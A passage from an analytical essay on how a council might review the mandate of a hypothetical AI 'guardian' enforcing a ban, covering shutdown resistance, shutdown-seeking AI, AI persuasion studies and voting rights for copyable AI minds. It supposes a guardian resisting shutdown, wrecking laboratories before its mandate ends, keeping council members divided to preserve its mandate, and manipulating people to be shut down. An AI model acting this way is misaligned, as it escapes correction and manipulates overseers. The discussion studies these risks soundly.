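Thorstad doubts that the danger is as general as the theorem suggests. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner says so, and an AI system could likewise want to continue only as long as nobody asks it to stop. In experiments, some current models have resisted being stopped in some situations. Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence about how systems would behave if a catastrophe were at stake. He also warns that designs meant to solve the problem can make a system considerably worse at its job, which could cause a guardian to miss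 a machine.

A known end date creates another problem, because a guardian that behaves well only to keep people's trust has less reason to do so as the date approaches, like an employee in the last week of a job. If a guardian cared only about preventing engineered epidemics and expected to lose its mandate in December, it might use November to wreck every laboratory capable of building the machines. A surprise date would reduce this risk, but people need time to prepare. A continuation default makes a sudden loss of power less likely, but a guardian that wanted to keep the ban would then need only 41 supporters on the council instead of 60, and could get its way just by keeping members divided.

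Designers could also build a system whose goal is to be shut down. Goldstein (2024) defends this idea in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, partly because such a system would turn itself off instead of doing harm if it discovered how to escape human control. The main objection is that it might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it seems, but it would be serious for a guardian under a lapse default, because the guardian would only need to cause one deadlock to be shut down.

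### Taking advice from a better persuader

After decades of AI enforcement, council members would probably have to rely on AI systems to tell them what the ban had prevented and what its downsides were. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such systems persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

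| Persuader | Average shift toward the proposal, compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a £1,000 prize. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

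The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

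Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much less to worry about in everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, those effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no sign of such effects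 outside studies.

This is less comforting for a scheduled review. Most people can avoid a long political argument with a chatbot, but council members would have a duty to hear the evidence just before they voted, so their situation is closer to the open conversation. With a 60-vote threshold, the deadlock range covers 19 levels of support, so a shift of 21 points could turn any deadlock into a decision. The real effect might be much smaller, because council members would know the subject better than survey participants do and would hear from rival advisers.

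The same research suggests some precautions. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. A council could therefore hear AI advice six months before it votes. It could also limit each briefing to a length that members can check. Warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found in two studies with 3,208 people that a short general warning made them harder to sway. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them, and showing them its exact instructions, reduced its influence on all 60 policies tested.

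That last method works only if the motive appears in the instructions, and a guardian's interest in its own renewal might not appear there. The council should get its advice from systems that other organizations built and that gain nothing from the result, although these might share training data and blind spots with the guardian.

### Votes for minds that can be copied

By the time of a distant review, some AI systems might have interests that deserve a vote. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe. They also argue that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humanity, partly because people could mass-produce digital minds.

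Suppose the council sends a deadlocked question to a worldwide referendum in which 4 billion people and a million AI systems vote. If every system copies itself once a month and each copy gets a vote, the AI systems will outnumber the human voters within a year, and whoever owns the most computers could win the referendum. Copying would also lead to absurd results under Condorcet's argument that a law loses its authority once newcomers outnumber the original voters. He estimated that this takes about 20 years, but copying could shorten it to one year.

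A drafter could close the electoral roll several years before the vote, or make all copies of one system share a single vote. Sharing a vote seems fair while the copies are nearly identical, but becomes less fair as they have different experiences and come to disagree. Either way, the roll should probably exclude copies of the guardian, since they might be voting on their own mandate.

Another solution is to give AI systems their own chamber and require both chambers to agree. Neither group could then outvote the other, no matter how many copies of an AI anyone made. But this would make deadlocks more common. If 65 of 100 human members and 55 of 100 AI members wanted to repeal the ban, and each chamber needed 60 votes, the repeal would fail and the default would apply.
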